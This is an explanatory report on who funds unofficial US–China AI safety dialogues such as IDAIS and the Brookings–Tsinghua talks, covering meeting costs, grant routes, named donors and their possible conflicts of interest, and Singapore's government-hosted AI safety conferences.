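# Who pays for unofficial AI diplomacy, and how the money affects its credibility

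## What unofficial AI dialogues are, what they cost and how the money travels

Unofficial AI diplomacy brings together scientists, former officials and policy experts from rival countries, above all the United States and China, to discuss the dangers of advanced artificial intelligence. The participants do not negotiate for their governments. They meet privately for a few days in a hotel, country house or university, and sometimes publish a joint statement afterward. A well-known precedent is the Pugwash Conferences, which began bringing Soviet and Western scientists together in 1957 to discuss nuclear weapons. The meetings require money for rooms, flights and interpreters, and outsiders often judge a meeting partly by who paid for it.

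### The three tracks

Diplomats and scholars sort these contacts by "track". Track I is official diplomacy, in which government representatives can commit their states. The United States and China tried this on AI once under the Biden administration. In Brookings' podcast *From Geneva* (2026), Ryan Hass, a veteran of the US government, calls that attempt "shambolic" because the two sides arrived with different ideas of the agenda and of what the meeting should achieve. In September 2026, Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) reported in *AISN #82* that a new official dialogue was starting around Xi Jinping's visit to the White House.

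Track II dialogues take place outside government. *International AI safety dialogues* (Guest, Aird and Heide, 2023), a guide for organizers, uses an older definition from the conflict resolution literature: informal contact between members of hostile groups or nations, meant to develop strategies, influence public opinion and organize resources in ways that could help settle the conflict. Participants may know people in government very well, but they speak for themselves. In Track 1.5 dialogues, which fall between official diplomacy and Track II, serving officials attend in a personal capacity alongside people from outside government.

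In practice, the line between Track 1.5 and Track II is hard to find, mainly because people who attend Track II meetings report back to their governments. Founders Pledge, a donor adviser that has funded several of these dialogues, describes in *Theories of Change for Track II Diplomacy* an unspoken agreement that both sides will brief their officials even when no official was in the room. One American participant said he assumed that someone at every meeting was there to collect information about his side, and that he didn't mind, since a report sent through intelligence channels would reach Beijing faster. Official observers sometimes join meetings labelled Track II, and Founders Pledge says Chinese participants come only with the Communist Party's permission. For these reasons, Founders Pledge finds the term "Track 1.5" of little use and prefers to think of a spectrum.

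The label "Track II" on an announcement does not mean that governments were absent or uninformed, even though the scientists who took part were not negotiators. International Dialogues on AI Safety's *Bringing together senior scientists from around the world to mitigate extreme risks* reports that after two of the scientists' dialogues in China, in Beijing in 2024 and in Shanghai in 2025, the participants presented their statements to senior Chinese officials. It also lists an assistant chief executive of Singapore's Infocomm and Media Development Authority, a government agency, among the signatories of a 2024 statement from Venice.

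Organizers want unofficial dialogues to have some connection to policymaking. Founders Pledge advises donors against paying for dialogues that have none, because an international scientific conference would do just as well. A former Defense Department policymaker told Founders Pledge that in 2020 Chinese officials feared an American attack in the South China Sea and sent signals through unofficial dialogues. According to this account, the warning reached the Pentagon, whose leaders called their Chinese counterparts to deny any such plan. This is one anonymous interview, so it shows what organizers hope for more than how often it happens. Organizers do have to avoid posing as envoys, since the Logan Act of 1799 makes certain unauthorized diplomacy by Americans a crime.

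### Four series of meetings

Four series supply most of the examples that follow.

The International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS) bring together senior computer scientists and a few governance experts to agree on short statements about extreme risks. Yoshua Bengio, Andrew Yao, Stuart Russell and Ya-Qin Zhang convened the first at Ditchley Park, near Oxford, in October 2023, and the nonprofit Safe AI Forum runs the series. Meetings in Beijing, Venice and Shanghai followed, and the fifth took place at the Royal Society in London in April 2026, according to *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤:防范人工智能驱动的攻击行为对社会造成大范围危害* (2026), a notice from Tsinghua AIR, Zhang's institute at Tsinghua University in Beijing.

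The Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, and Tsinghua's Center for International Security and Strategy have run a dialogue on AI and national security since 2019. Its participants include former White House staff such as Hass. Part of their work has been the dull but useful task of agreeing on what each side means by words such as "autonomy".

INHR, a non-governmental organization, holds talks with the China Arms Control and Disarmament Association, including a session on risks at the intersection of AI and biology. Former American officials attend, including the retired general Jack Shanahan. One of these officials has described debriefing old colleagues over a beer.

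The National Committee on U.S.-China Relations, a New York nonprofit, runs a Track II dialogue on the digital economy, covering AI, semiconductors and wireless networks. It held the eighth round in Beijing on 28–31 October 2025 with the China-U.S. Green Fund. The committee's *U.S.-China Track II Dialogue on the Digital Economy Consensus Agreement* (2025) lists sixteen Chinese and eight American delegates. Few people do this work, and one of the Chinese delegates, Xiao Qian of Tsinghua, also represents the Chinese side in the Brookings dialogue.

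### What a meeting costs

Founders Pledge puts the usual cost at between $100,000 and $300,000 a session. This is the best public figure, but it comes from one donor adviser's experience, and the only costs listed behind it are a week of hotel and conference rooms and the organizing of briefings before and after. It is unclear whether the range includes airfares, which matter a great deal for a meeting that draws people from two continents.

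Some of the spending looks lavish, and donors ask about it. Founders Pledge defends business-class seats, good hotels, catered dinners and subsidized drinks by arguing that the useful talk happens outside the formal sessions. Chinese participants often read out prepared statements at the table and speak more freely in the corridor, and nearly every organizer and participant Founders Pledge interviewed stressed the importance of meeting in person. Video calls don't allow these informal conversations and are easier to bug. Senior people may also decline an invitation to a cheap event or take it as a lack of respect. The argument is plausible, but it rests on interviews with people who organize and attend these meetings and so would benefit from the spending. Founders Pledge concludes only that if expensive dialogues achieve more, a cheap one is not necessarily better value.

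The budget below is for a hypothetical meeting of forty people for three days in a third country such as Switzerland or Singapore, both of which Guest and colleagues suggest as fairly neutral ground. It draws on two published prices, and the other figures are assumptions. Foundry (2025), a Canadian organization with no link to AI diplomacy, obtained a hotel estimate for a two-day meeting of about 180 people. The estimate put a standard room at $289 a night, or about $339 with taxes and fees, and came to about $138 per person per day for the meeting itself (presumably in Canadian dollars). Penn State Extended Learning, a university office that manages conferences for outside clients, charges $7,100 plus $40 per person per day in fiscal year 2027, or $11,900 for this meeting.

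| Item | Assumption | US dollars |
|---|---|---|
| Flights | 30 long-haul business-class tickets at $5,000; 10 short trips at $600 | 156,000 |
| Hotel | 40 people, 4 nights, $350 a night with tax | 56,000 |
| Venue and meals | 40 people, 3 days, $200 a day | 24,000 |
| Interpreters | 4 people, 3 days, $1,200 a day; $5,600 for booth and headsets | 20,000 |
| Staff | $11,900 for conference management; 4 months of staff time at $8,000 | 43,900 |
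| Briefings before and after | Rooms, travel and printing in two capitals | 15,000 |
| Total | | 314,900 |

Flights make up half of the total. Flying the thirty long-haul travelers in economy at $1,500 each would cut the total by $105,000, to $209,900, well within Founders Pledge's range. Honoraria, which some organizers pay to attract prominent guests, would raise it.

A donor who pictures a conference tends to forget the last three lines. Interpreters let people argue in the language they think in, and Guest and colleagues also recommend glossaries of technical terms, which take expert time to write. One reason for this help came up at the National Committee's 2025 round, where delegates noted that the Chinese word *anquan* covers both "safety" and "security", while Americans use the two words for different things. Staff spend most of their time deciding whom to invite and persuading them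 to come. The briefings include a warning to participants beforehand about who may be listening, a debriefing afterwards to weigh which claims to believe, and visits to officials who might use the results. Without the briefings, the meeting still takes place, but its ideas may never reach anyone who can act on them.

### Who handles the money

Four roles are common, and one organization can fill several of them. The organizer plans the dialogue, invites the participants and runs the sessions. The funder supplies the money. The host is the local institution that provides the venue and often pays local costs. A fiscal sponsor is a registered charity that receives and manages grants for a project without its own charitable status.

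Three organizations, not counting any donors, were behind the third IDAIS meeting, held in Venice in September 2024. The Safe AI Forum organized it in partnership with the Berggruen Institute, a think tank whose Venice building, the Casa dei Tre Oci, was the venue. *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good*, an article in the institute's magazine, Noema, describes the series. FAR.AI, a Californian AI safety nonprofit, was the fiscal sponsor, according to its announcement *Scientists Call for Global AI Safety Preparedness to Avert Catastrophic Risks*.

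Now follow a single dollar from a donor to the hotel's invoice.

The simplest route is a direct grant. A foundation signs an agreement with the organizer, such as a think tank, and transfers the money, and the organizer pays the hotel. If the agreement is a project grant, the organizer must spend the money on that meeting, and an auditor could trace it there. If it is core support, which funds the organization's work in general, the money joins a common pool and nobody can tell afterwards which donor paid for what. Even a direct grant may involve an intermediary at the donor's end. Founders Pledge makes some grants from its own fund. For others, it advises a member who wants to give and acts as the legal donor on the member's behalf, so the organizer may record Founders Pledge as the donor instead of the member. In other cases, it only advises an outside philanthropist, who then gives independently.

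The second route runs through a fiscal sponsor. A young project often has no legal existence of its own, and many American foundations find it much easier to give to a registered charity. So the donor sends the dollar to the sponsor, which credits it to the project, commonly after keeping a few cents as a fee. The sponsor or the project then pays the hotel. The Safe AI Forum worked this way from 2023, with FAR.AI as its sponsor. Founders Pledge's recommendation from that period describes FAR.AI as the umbrella organization for IDAIS, and donors who followed it would have given to FAR.AI. The arrangement was meant to be temporary. *Advancing global action to minimize extreme AI risks*, FAR.AI's profile of the series, dates the separation to the second half of 2024. *Safe AI Forum Spins Out From FAR.AI* (2025), published that May, reports that the Safe AI Forum had obtained its own charitable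 status and that the handover was complete. FAR.AI's chief executive, Adam Gleave, joined the new organization's board in a personal capacity.

Like a pass-through, a fiscal sponsor takes in a donor's money and pays it out under its own name. But a pass-through hides where the money came from, while a fiscal sponsor is open about its role. FAR.AI, for example, publicly described the Safe AI Forum as its sponsored project, so anyone could work out that a gift to FAR.AI might be meant for the Forum.

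On the third route, the money never reaches the organizer. A host reserves the rooms, feeds the guests and pays the hotel from its own budget, which its own donors, a ministry or a company may have funded. This in-kind support does not appear as a grant in the organizer's accounts, so it is the easiest part of a dialogue's finances to overlook. In the sample budget, a host that covered hotel, venue and meals would reduce the total the organizer had to raise by $80,000, or about a quarter. Announcements tend to use vaguer terms, such as "partner." IDAIS lists the Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute and the Shanghai AI Laboratory as partners of its 2025 meeting, but a partner might have paid for every dinner or only lent its name.

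Most meetings probably mix the three routes. A grant might pay for the flights, for example, while a host covers the rooms. Such a meeting has several funders, and the organizer may be the only one who knows them all.

### Why governments rarely pay, and why one grant is not enough

Some governments pay for these dialogues, but official money is scarce, even though governments stand to gain from the meetings and the cost is trivial beside a defense budget. One reason is deniability. R. David Edelman, who takes part in the Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue and has worked in government, points out that Track II lets people try out ideas while their governments keep full deniability, which is harder to do if a government has funded the meeting. In some capitals, talking to a rival is also a political liability, and opponents can find the spending in the budget and publicize it.

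Foreign ministries are also short of time and money. Officials deal with whatever is urgent, and Edelman says those he worked with had no time for hundred-hour dialogues or fifty-page studies of every question. Founders Pledge adds that governments underfund diplomacy and often lack their own technical experts. It calls what donors provide a "diplomatic subsidy", adapting a theory in political science that treats lobbying as free labor for legislators who already agree with the lobbyist. On this view, a dialogue does some of a diplomat's work without changing the diplomat's goals. This is a generous description from people who fund and run dialogues. A skeptic would answer that the people who do this work also decide which problems to work on.

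Organizers want money for several years because a single meeting seldom achieves much. Participants spend most of the early sessions exchanging information and only later, if at all, work on a problem together. Looking back on seven years with the Tsinghua group, Hass describes a jagged path on which some rounds seemed to produce nothing and others brought sharp progress. A donor who judged the dialogue by one of the unproductive rounds would have stopped funding it too early. People also speak more frankly to someone they have met several times, although Guest and colleagues point out that always inviting the same guests means fewer people get to know each other.

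Elections are the other reason. Founders Pledge imagines an American president who loses office just as official and unofficial talks are making progress, and a successor with no interest in either. If private donors have already committed funds, the unofficial talks can continue for four years, perhaps with some of the officials who have just lost their jobs, and diplomats won't have to start again from nothing. Delegates to the National Committee's 2025 round similarly called for contacts and working methods that outlast political transitions in both countries.

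The total cost of a dialogue is modest even after several meetings. At Founders Pledge's rates, the five IDAIS meetings between October 2023 and April 2026 would have cost between $500,000 and $1.5 million, and the National Committee's eight rounds between $800,000 and $2.4 million (rough arithmetic; neither is a published total). Organizers must also pay salaries between meetings, and an organizer with money for only one session must spend part of the year looking for the next donor. Founders Pledge favors grants over several years, but considers it an open problem how donors can promise money in advance and still hold organizers to account. It raises the possibility of making later payments depend on agreed markers of success, but a conversation meant to be deniable produces few of them.

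## Foundations and individual donors

Most of the traceable money for unofficial AI dialogues comes from private foundations and a few very rich people. Several publish lists of their individual grants, so outsiders can work out who supports an organizer and how much it depends on each donor. This is easiest for the Safe AI Forum, the nonprofit that runs IDAIS, because three of its donors publish such lists.

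### The Safe AI Forum's donors

The largest sum comes from Open Philanthropy, an American grantmaker which became Coefficient Giving in November 2025. It recommended two grants totaling $1,167,513 for the Forum's work on AI policy. The grants presumably date from between 2023, when the Forum began, and the name change.

Jaan Tallinn, the Estonian programmer who helped create Skype, supported the Forum twice in 2024. The Survival and Flourishing Fund, which organizes much of his giving, lists $580,000 from him for the Forum's general support in its *SFF-2024 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2024). The fund also records $500,000 from him that year for general support of IDAIS.

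The two grants have different recipients because the Forum was then leaving FAR.AI, its fiscal sponsor. The $580,000 grant is listed under FAR AI, Inc., and the $500,000 grant under the Forum's new nonprofit, the Safe Artificial Intelligence Forum Institute. According to *Advancing global action to minimize extreme AI risks*, the Forum's founders, Fynn Heide and Conor McGurk, had first worked with FAR.AI on the Oxford meeting. Once the Forum had its own charitable status, a foundation could pay it directly.

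The David and Lucile Packard Foundation, a large Californian foundation, has funded the Forum. Its *SAFE Artificial Intelligence Forum Institute* lists grants of $300,000 in 2025 and $150,000 in 2026, each for twelve months. The foundation describes the 2026 grant as "core support" but ties it to IDAIS, so the Forum presumably could not spend it on unrelated projects.

The six grants total $2,697,513. Open Philanthropy gave 43 percent of this, Tallinn 40 percent and Packard 17 percent. One of Tallinn's grants, for $580,000, is easy to miss because it was paid to FAR.AI. Without it, the total drops to $2,117,513, and the shares become 55 percent for Open Philanthropy, 24 percent for Tallinn and 21 percent for Packard.

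Unknown donors could change the shares again. Open Philanthropy and Tallinn together account for $2,247,513, and their joint share would fall below half only if the Forum had also received about $1.8 million from donors who appear on none of these lists.

The total is a poor guide to what IDAIS costs. In one respect it is too high, since much of the money supports the Forum in general. At Founders Pledge's rates, the five IDAIS meetings would have cost at most $1.5 million. The Forum also does other work. *AI Governance Research as the Proving Ground for U.S.–China Cooperation* (2026), a China Focus prize essay by Yaqi Li, mentions a March 2026 session at Fudan University in Shanghai, where the Forum's researchers and Chinese scholars compared how their countries regulate advanced AI.

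In another respect, the total is too low. Tallinn supported FAR.AI itself while the Forum was still part of it. The Survival and Flourishing Fund lists three general-support grants to FAR.AI in its 2023 rounds, worth $3,555,000 together. IDAIS first met in October of that year. Some of this money may have paid for the staff behind the meeting, but nobody outside FAR.AI could say how much. The total also omits any rooms and meals that hosts provided.

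It is also unclear whether Tallinn still gives to the Forum. The Fund lists no grant to the Forum in its 2025 and 2026 rounds, but according to its site, recent recommendations may be missing. Its list of grants from the committee behind the $500,000 stops at 2024. If Tallinn has given nothing since then, the grants with a known year fell from $1,080,000 in 2024 to $300,000 in 2025 and $150,000 in 2026. The Forum would then rely on Coefficient Giving, savings or donors who do not publish their grants.

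The Forum's Form 990, the annual return that American charities file with the tax authorities, would help to settle this. It states total income, so a reader could subtract the known grants to see how much remains. The public copy would not identify the remaining donors, since most charities may remove contributors' names from it.

### Grants to other dialogues

Fewer figures are available for the other series. Founders Pledge lists four grants to dialogues that it made or advised on. Two are explicitly about AI: $100,000 for the Brookings dialogue and €115,000 for the session on AI and biology that INHR organized with the China Arms Control and Disarmament Association. A third, of $100,000, went to a US–China dialogue at Carnegie China, a center of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, but Founders Pledge doesn't give the subject. The fourth, of $200,000, went to talks on nuclear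 risks organized by the Pacific Forum, a research institute in Honolulu, and the China Foundation for International and Strategic Studies in Beijing.

Founders Pledge also contributed to two larger projects that include dialogues among Americans, Chinese and Russians, one at the Carnegie Endowment ($2.4 million) and one at the RAND Corporation on risks in space ($3 million). It is unknown how much of either sum paid for the dialogues.

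China Focus names two more funders of the Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue, the Berggruen Institute and the Minderoo Foundation, an Australian philanthropy. The essay gives no sums or dates, and its claim would need confirmation from Brookings before anyone relied on it. They cannot be the only donors, since Founders Pledge gave $100,000. The Berggruen Institute also provided the Venice venue for IDAIS, another dialogue series.

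| Funder | Recipient or organizer | Sum | Year | Stated purpose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open Philanthropy | Safe AI Forum | $1,167,513 (two grants) | 2023–2025 (inferred) | Work on AI policy |
| Jaan Tallinn, through the Survival and Flourishing Fund | Safe AI Forum, paid to FAR.AI | $580,000 | 2024 | General support |
| Jaan Tallinn, through the Survival and Flourishing Fund | Safe AI Forum | $500,000 | 2024 | General support of IDAIS |
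| Packard Foundation | Safe AI Forum | $300,000 | 2025 | IDAIS |
| Packard Foundation | Safe AI Forum | $150,000 | 2026 | Core support for IDAIS |
| Founders Pledge | Brookings | $100,000 | Not stated | US–China AI dialogue |
| Founders Pledge | INHR and the China Arms Control and Disarmament Association | €115,000 | Not stated | Session on AI and biological risks |
| Founders Pledge | Carnegie China | $100,000 | Not stated | US–China dialogue |
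| Founders Pledge | Pacific Forum and the China Foundation for International and Strategic Studies | $200,000 | Not stated | Dialogues on nuclear risks |
| Berggruen Institute and Minderoo Foundation, according to China Focus | Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue | Not stated | Not stated | Support for the dialogue |

The Safe AI Forum received more than nine-tenths of the itemized money for AI dialogues in this table. That share reflects which donors publish their grants more than who spends the most. The Brookings–Tsinghua group has held twelve rounds, according to China Focus. At Founders Pledge's rates, those would have cost at least $1.2 million, although any rounds held online would have been cheaper. The table includes $100,000 of that.

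The Ford Foundation, the Henry Luce Foundation and Carnegie Corporation of New York have supported American exchanges with China for decades, but none of them is among the funders identified here. They may be paying for part of these dialogues through core support to a think tank, which would appear in a grant list under the think tank's name, with no mention of AI.

### How donors choose

At a traditional foundation, an applicant's most important contact is usually the program officer, an employee in charge of one field. The officer looks for promising organizations, questions them and makes the case for a grant to senior staff or trustees. Packard broadly works this way. It paid for IDAIS out of "Special Initiatives" in 2025 and classed the 2026 grant under democracy, rights and governance. The dialogue may therefore now have to compete with different applicants.

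Open Philanthropy also relies on staff who know a field and often approach organizations themselves. Its grant pages use the word "recommend" because staff make the case for a grant, while the money comes largely from Good Ventures, the foundation of Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna. An officer can follow a grantee for years and judge whether an unpublicized meeting was worth its cost. But outsiders see little of the reasoning. For example, Open Philanthropy's public explanation for $1,167,513 in funding is two sentences long.

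Tallinn's $580,000 came through a more unusual method, the "S-Process" (short for "Simulation Process"). Each member of a panel of outside recommenders writes a marginal utility function for each applicant, which specifies how much good an additional dollar would do given how much the applicant would already have. The recommenders discuss the applicants and revise their functions. Tallinn sets his own functions for how much he wants to defer to each recommender. Software then simulates many ways of delegating the money, and in 2024 Tallinn could adjust the final amounts.

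An example with invented numbers shows how this divides a budget. Suppose a recommender has $700,000 to split between a dialogue and a research lab. She rates the dialogue's first dollar at 10 points, and the value of each further dollar falls steadily to zero at $500,000. The lab's first dollar is worth 8 points, and the value falls steadily to zero at $800,000. The best split makes the next dollar equally valuable in both places. The dialogue therefore gets $300,000 and the lab $400,000, and the next dollar is worth 4 points at either. The dialogue gets less, even though its first dollar is worth more, because the value of extra money falls faster there. This is probably realistic, since once a dialogue has paid for flights, interpreters and a small staff, the next $100,000 is harder to spend well.

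In the 2024 round, twelve recommenders were divided into a Main Track of six people and Fairness and Freedom Tracks of three each. The Main Track allotted the Forum $545,000, and the other two tracks allotted it nothing. The remaining $36,000 came from a simulated recommender that averaged all twelve people's functions (figures are rounded). The six recommenders on the Fairness and Freedom Tracks may still have valued the dialogues, since each track had a limited budget and many applicants. Work on China could also get funding from these tracks, as the Fairness Track gave $109,000 to the Oxford China Policy Lab, a research group that studies the US–China relationship and AI. Still, the Forum would have received almost nothing in a round with only those two tracks, so its funding depended heavily on Tallinn's choice of recommenders.

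Panels also offer partial transparency. The Survival and Flourishing Fund publishes the amount each track recommended, which is more than most foundations do, but only six of the twelve recommenders agreed to have their names published. According to the announcement, some grants may fall through for practical reasons, so the listed sums are planned amounts rather than confirmed payments.

Tallinn's $500,000 to IDAIS came from a different body, the Initiative Committee. It consists of Tallinn, two advisers, Andrew Critch and Eric Rogstad, and two to five anonymous voters at a time. Its members approach groups that could serve priorities Tallinn and Critch wrote, and the committee does not take applications. People can email proposals to an address that the Survival and Flourishing Fund calls "by-default unresponsive". The Forum therefore received money from Tallinn twice in the same year,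 once by applying and once because the committee approached it.

Tallinn's name may not appear on the recipient's bank statement when a grant comes through the Survival and Flourishing Fund or the Initiative Committee. The Fund evaluates applications and then helps donors pay, rather than keeping an ordinary pool of grant money. Some payments go through a donor-advised fund, an account at a public charity from which a donor recommends gifts. The Fund has one at the Silicon Valley Community Foundation. A related company, Survival and Flourishing Corp, processes the Initiative Committee's grants.

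Founders Pledge, which advises donors, recommends that funders ask whether a dialogue deals with an important issue, whether the organizer can attract influential people, and how ideas from the meeting would reach officials. It thinks dialogues compare well on cost with research projects, roundtables and newspaper articles, which are less direct ways of trying to reach the same officials.

Perhaps the strongest argument for funding dialogues concerns China. An American foundation that wants better AI policy in Washington can pay a think tank to work on it. Doing the same in Beijing may be illegal or look like an influence operation, and the donor may not understand Chinese policymaking well enough to choose a good recipient. Some donors also dislike funding organizations with ties to the party-state, or worry about subsidizing sensitive technology. A dialogue avoids some of these problems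 because the donor can pay for a meeting with influential Chinese experts without funding their institutions.

Founders Pledge supports the claim that dialogues have influence mainly by citing the Pugwash conferences and Soviet arms control, but admits that it does not know how far the lesson applies to China. Its argument explains why a dialogue might be the best available tool in China, but does not show that it works.

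### Where the fortunes came from

Moskovitz made his money as a co-founder of Facebook. Tallinn made his first fortune from Skype and became an early investor in AI companies, including DeepMind before Google bought it in 2014. In 2021 he led a $124 million funding round for Anthropic, then a new company and now one of the leading AI developers. Moskovitz invested in the same round. Money from the two men accounts for about 83 percent of the Safe AI Forum's known grants, and both have invested in a company that any international limit on advanced AI would affect. The grant lists don't show what either stake is worth today.

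It is hard to say which way this interest would push them. An investor in an American AI company might gain if talks persuaded Chinese developers to slow down, or if new safety rules favored companies that already spend heavily on safety. The same investor would lose if the talks led to limits on how powerful new models can be, as some of the scientists at IDAIS want. Their other grants suggest that profit is not the main motive. For 2026, the Survival and Flourishing Fund lists $1,017,000 from Tallinn and $480,000 from Moskovitz for PauseAI Global, which campaigns for a halt to the development of the most advanced AI. Few people would fund such a campaign to protect an investment. Sincere motives do not remove the financial interest, though, and a wary official in Beijing or Washington has no reason to look at their other grants.

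Packard's money comes from Hewlett-Packard, the computer company that David Packard co-founded, and the foundation is further from today's AI developers. However, the Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* names Packard and Tallinn among the supporters of a fund that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI also paid for. The fund links donors to the companies, but it supports technical research, not dialogues.

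The members of Founders Pledge are mostly entrepreneurs who promise to donate part of what they earn from selling their companies. An adviser's published list does not name the member, if any, who provided the $100,000 for Brookings, so readers cannot tell from it whether an individual donor's interests were involved.

The money behind the Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue is tied to business interests, including trade with China. Nicolas Berggruen is an investor, and Minderoo's wealth comes from Andrew and Nicola Forrest's holdings in Fortescue, an Australian mining company that sells most of its iron ore to China. A critic in Washington might see those sales as a greater threat to the dialogue's independence than any shares in an AI company. Again, this is a possible interest, and there is no sign that it affected the talks. But a check on donors to dialogues about AI and China should cover their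 business with China as well as their investments in AI.

### A small circle of donors

An organizer can depend on a grant that is a small part of the donor's giving. Tallinn's $1,080,000 for the Forum in 2024 was about 3 percent of the roughly $36 million in that year's main S-Process round and Initiative Committee list, but it is 40 percent of everything the Forum is known to have received. If Tallinn stopped funding the dialogues, his giving would change little, but the Forum would have to look for a new donor or cut staff.

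The donors are also less independent of one another than the shares suggest. Until recently, Tallinn's panels and Moskovitz's professional staff chose grants separately, so a project rejected by one could still try the other. In 2026 Moskovitz joined Tallinn as a funder in the S-Process, and most of that year's awards list both men as funders. If this continues, an organizer rejected by one panel may lose access to some of both donors' money. The organizer could still apply to Open Philanthropy's successor, which has its own staff and budget.

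Some of the same money supports the scientists who take part. Tallinn's largest Initiative Committee grant in 2024, $4 million, went to Mila, the Montreal institute that Yoshua Bengio founded, for a program on safe AI. In 2023 Tallinn gave $631,000 to a collaboration with the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley, which Stuart Russell founded. Bengio and Russell both helped convene the first IDAIS meeting. Critch, who advises the committee that chose to fund IDAIS, worked full-time at Russell's center and still works there part-time. Founders Pledge is linked to the same network as the receiving charity for Tallinn's $1,083,000 grant to the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank.

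None of this is evidence of favoritism. Few people work on extreme risks from AI, so a donor who wants to reduce them will keep encountering the same people. Bengio and Russell were also famous long before these grants. But when a dialogue's donors, advisers and conveners already know and support one another, hardly anyone involved has a reason to ask whether the dialogue is worth the money. Packard's grants are useful partly because they come from outside this circle, but they are the smallest of the three and fell by half in 2026.

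The donors' shared outlook affects which dialogues exist, even if no donor comments on an agenda. The Survival and Flourishing Fund supports organizations concerned with "the long-term survival and flourishing of sentient life", and Open Philanthropy files its grants to the Forum under potential risks from advanced AI. A dialogue between American and Chinese experts on loss of control over AI would fit both descriptions, but one on wages, censorship or the treatment of data workers would need other funders.

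Founders Pledge warns that dialogues may lift one group of experts above the rest of their field and amplify the loudest voices. It advises funders to support a range of viewpoints unless they are highly confident in one community. It also thinks some dialogues lean slightly left and would benefit from more conservative participants. For meetings that might look like influence operations, its ideal funder comes from a neutral country with no interest in the outcome. No identified donor in the table clearly meets that standard. Packard and Moskovitz are American, Tallinn is from Estonia, a NATO member, and Minderoo is based in Australia, a close American ally.

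There is still a good case for these donors. It is hard to see who else would have paid for five IDAIS meetings in under three years. An essay in China Focus also argues that AI dialogues continued after 2025 because they had never depended on presidents and ministers. Climate cooperation had relied on top-level support, and it shrank when Donald Trump withdrew that support in his first term. The comparison is suggestive, but climate talks and AI dialogues differ in many other ways, and the essay does not examine any privately funded dialogue that collapsed.

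According to the same essay, this independence limits the dialogues' influence on American AI policy. The people who shape that policy mostly work at think tanks that concentrate on competition with China and take money from government contracts and donors close to the defense industry. They seldom mix with the people who attend the dialogues, whose support comes from philanthropists worried about AI safety, and the two groups have different employers and readers. China Focus gives the example of the glossary of AI terms that Brookings and Tsinghua wrote together. It considers the glossary more precise than anything the American government has produced, but says it has no route into the work of the federal agency that sets technical standards.

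## Governments, universities and companies

Governments, universities and companies also support unofficial AI dialogues, but much of this support does not come as grants. A ministry may run a conference, a university may lend rooms and its professors' time, and a company may send its engineers and pay their fares. These funders' aims are usually easier to work out than their spending.

### Singapore's conference

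Singapore is the best-documented case of a government that brings independent experts together to discuss AI risks, and it presumably pays most of the bill. The first Singapore Conference on AI, in December 2023, gathered 42 experts for three days to write down important open questions about the technology. According to the conference's *SCAI 2023*, the communications ministry and the government's Smart Nation Group organized it with the Topos Institute, a research nonprofit. The second conference, on 26 April 2025, dealt with AI safety and drew more than 100 people. According to the conference's *SCAI 2025*, the Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), a government agency that both regulates and promotes digital industries, organized it with support from its parent ministry. IMDA held another meeting, *International Scientific Exchange 2026*, from 17 to 19 May 2026 in a hotel on the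 resort island of Sentosa.

The last two meetings each produced a "Singapore Consensus", a list of research problems that the participants consider urgent. The 2025 version covers ways to assess the risks of AI systems, build trustworthy ones and control them after release. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026) adds a fourth area, how societies can prepare for failures and misuse. It excludes policy research.

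These meetings are probably closest to Track 1.5, though they don't fit any track neatly. A government organizes them, and the 2026 contributors include people from public bodies in Britain, the European Union, India, Japan and South Korea. But nobody negotiates for a state, and most contributors work at universities, nonprofits and companies.

The organizers did not give the conference's cost in their announcements. At the prices in the sample budget for a forty-person meeting, venue and meals for 100 people over three days would cost $60,000, and four nights in a hotel another $140,000. It is unclear whether Singapore paid for the rooms or for anyone's flights. Four of the seven people in the 2026 secretariat work for IMDA. If each spent three months on the conference, their time would add $96,000 at the sample budget's assumed rate of $8,000 a month.

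Holding a meeting alongside a larger conference can shift part of its cost to the participants' employers. The 2025 meeting took place while Singapore was hosting the International Conference on Learning Representations, a machine learning conference with some 8,500 participants. Josephine Teo, the minister for digital development, said in *Opening Remarks by Minister Josephine Teo at Singapore Conference on AI* (2025) that it made sense to organize a week of AI research events around the conference. Some of the scientists at the safety meeting would have been in town anyway, and their universities or companies had already bought their tickets.

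Singapore let outsiders do much of the planning. Teo thanked a committee of eight experts, including Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell and Ya-Qin Zhang, for shaping the 2025 program. The 2026 steering committee has fourteen members, of whom one works for the government and two others teach at Singapore's public universities. It includes all four scientists who convened the first IDAIS meeting. Jaan Tallinn, one of the main donors to IDAIS, also contributed to the 2026 document. Singapore's funding therefore brought together much the same group of people as IDAIS, with more officials and companies.

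Teo is frank about what Singapore gains. In *Opening Speech by Minister Josephine Teo at the International Scientific Exchange* (2026), she said that the country can't outspend the biggest investors in AI. It wants to attract researchers and companies by being a place where people trust the technology, which makes safety "a vital aspect of our value proposition". She suggested that a company choosing a site for a research center should consider how well each location is governed. The ministry calls the conference a flagship event, and Singapore Conference on AI's *About SCAI* ties it to the national AI strategy.

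Singapore also benefits diplomatically. In *Strengthening global AI Safety*, IMDA officials present the Consensus as a common language for the ten countries then in the Association of Southeast Asian Nations, whose working group on AI governance Singapore chairs. Teo worries that small countries will come to depend on AI systems they do not control and cannot inspect. Such countries have few ways to influence the developers, and hosting the developers' scientists is one of the cheaper ones.

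Singapore also has good relations with both superpowers. It has discussed AI safety with China in an official digital policy dialogue and has worked with the United States to align their approaches to AI governance. This helps to explain why people from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft contributed to the 2026 document alongside people from Alibaba, ByteDance, Huawei and Ant Group. The American or Chinese government would have struggled to bring them together. Max Tegmark, an MIT professor who helped to plan the meetings, told Euronews (2025) that an earlier summit in Paris had left the false impression that people disagree about AI safety, and that Singapore had been clever to show otherwise.

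But a government that is neutral between Washington and Beijing may still have an interest in the companies. On 20 May 2026, the day after the exchange ended, Teo announced new partnerships at a technology summit that IMDA also hosted. Her ministry signed a memorandum with OpenAI, which committed more than S$300 million to Singapore's AI industry, according to IMDA's *Singapore Deepens AI Ecosystem with Global Collaborators to Accelerate Real-World Deployment* (2026). Google also signed a partnership, and Nvidia announced a research laboratory. The safety meeting probably cost less than one percent of OpenAI's commitment, even if every guest flew business class.

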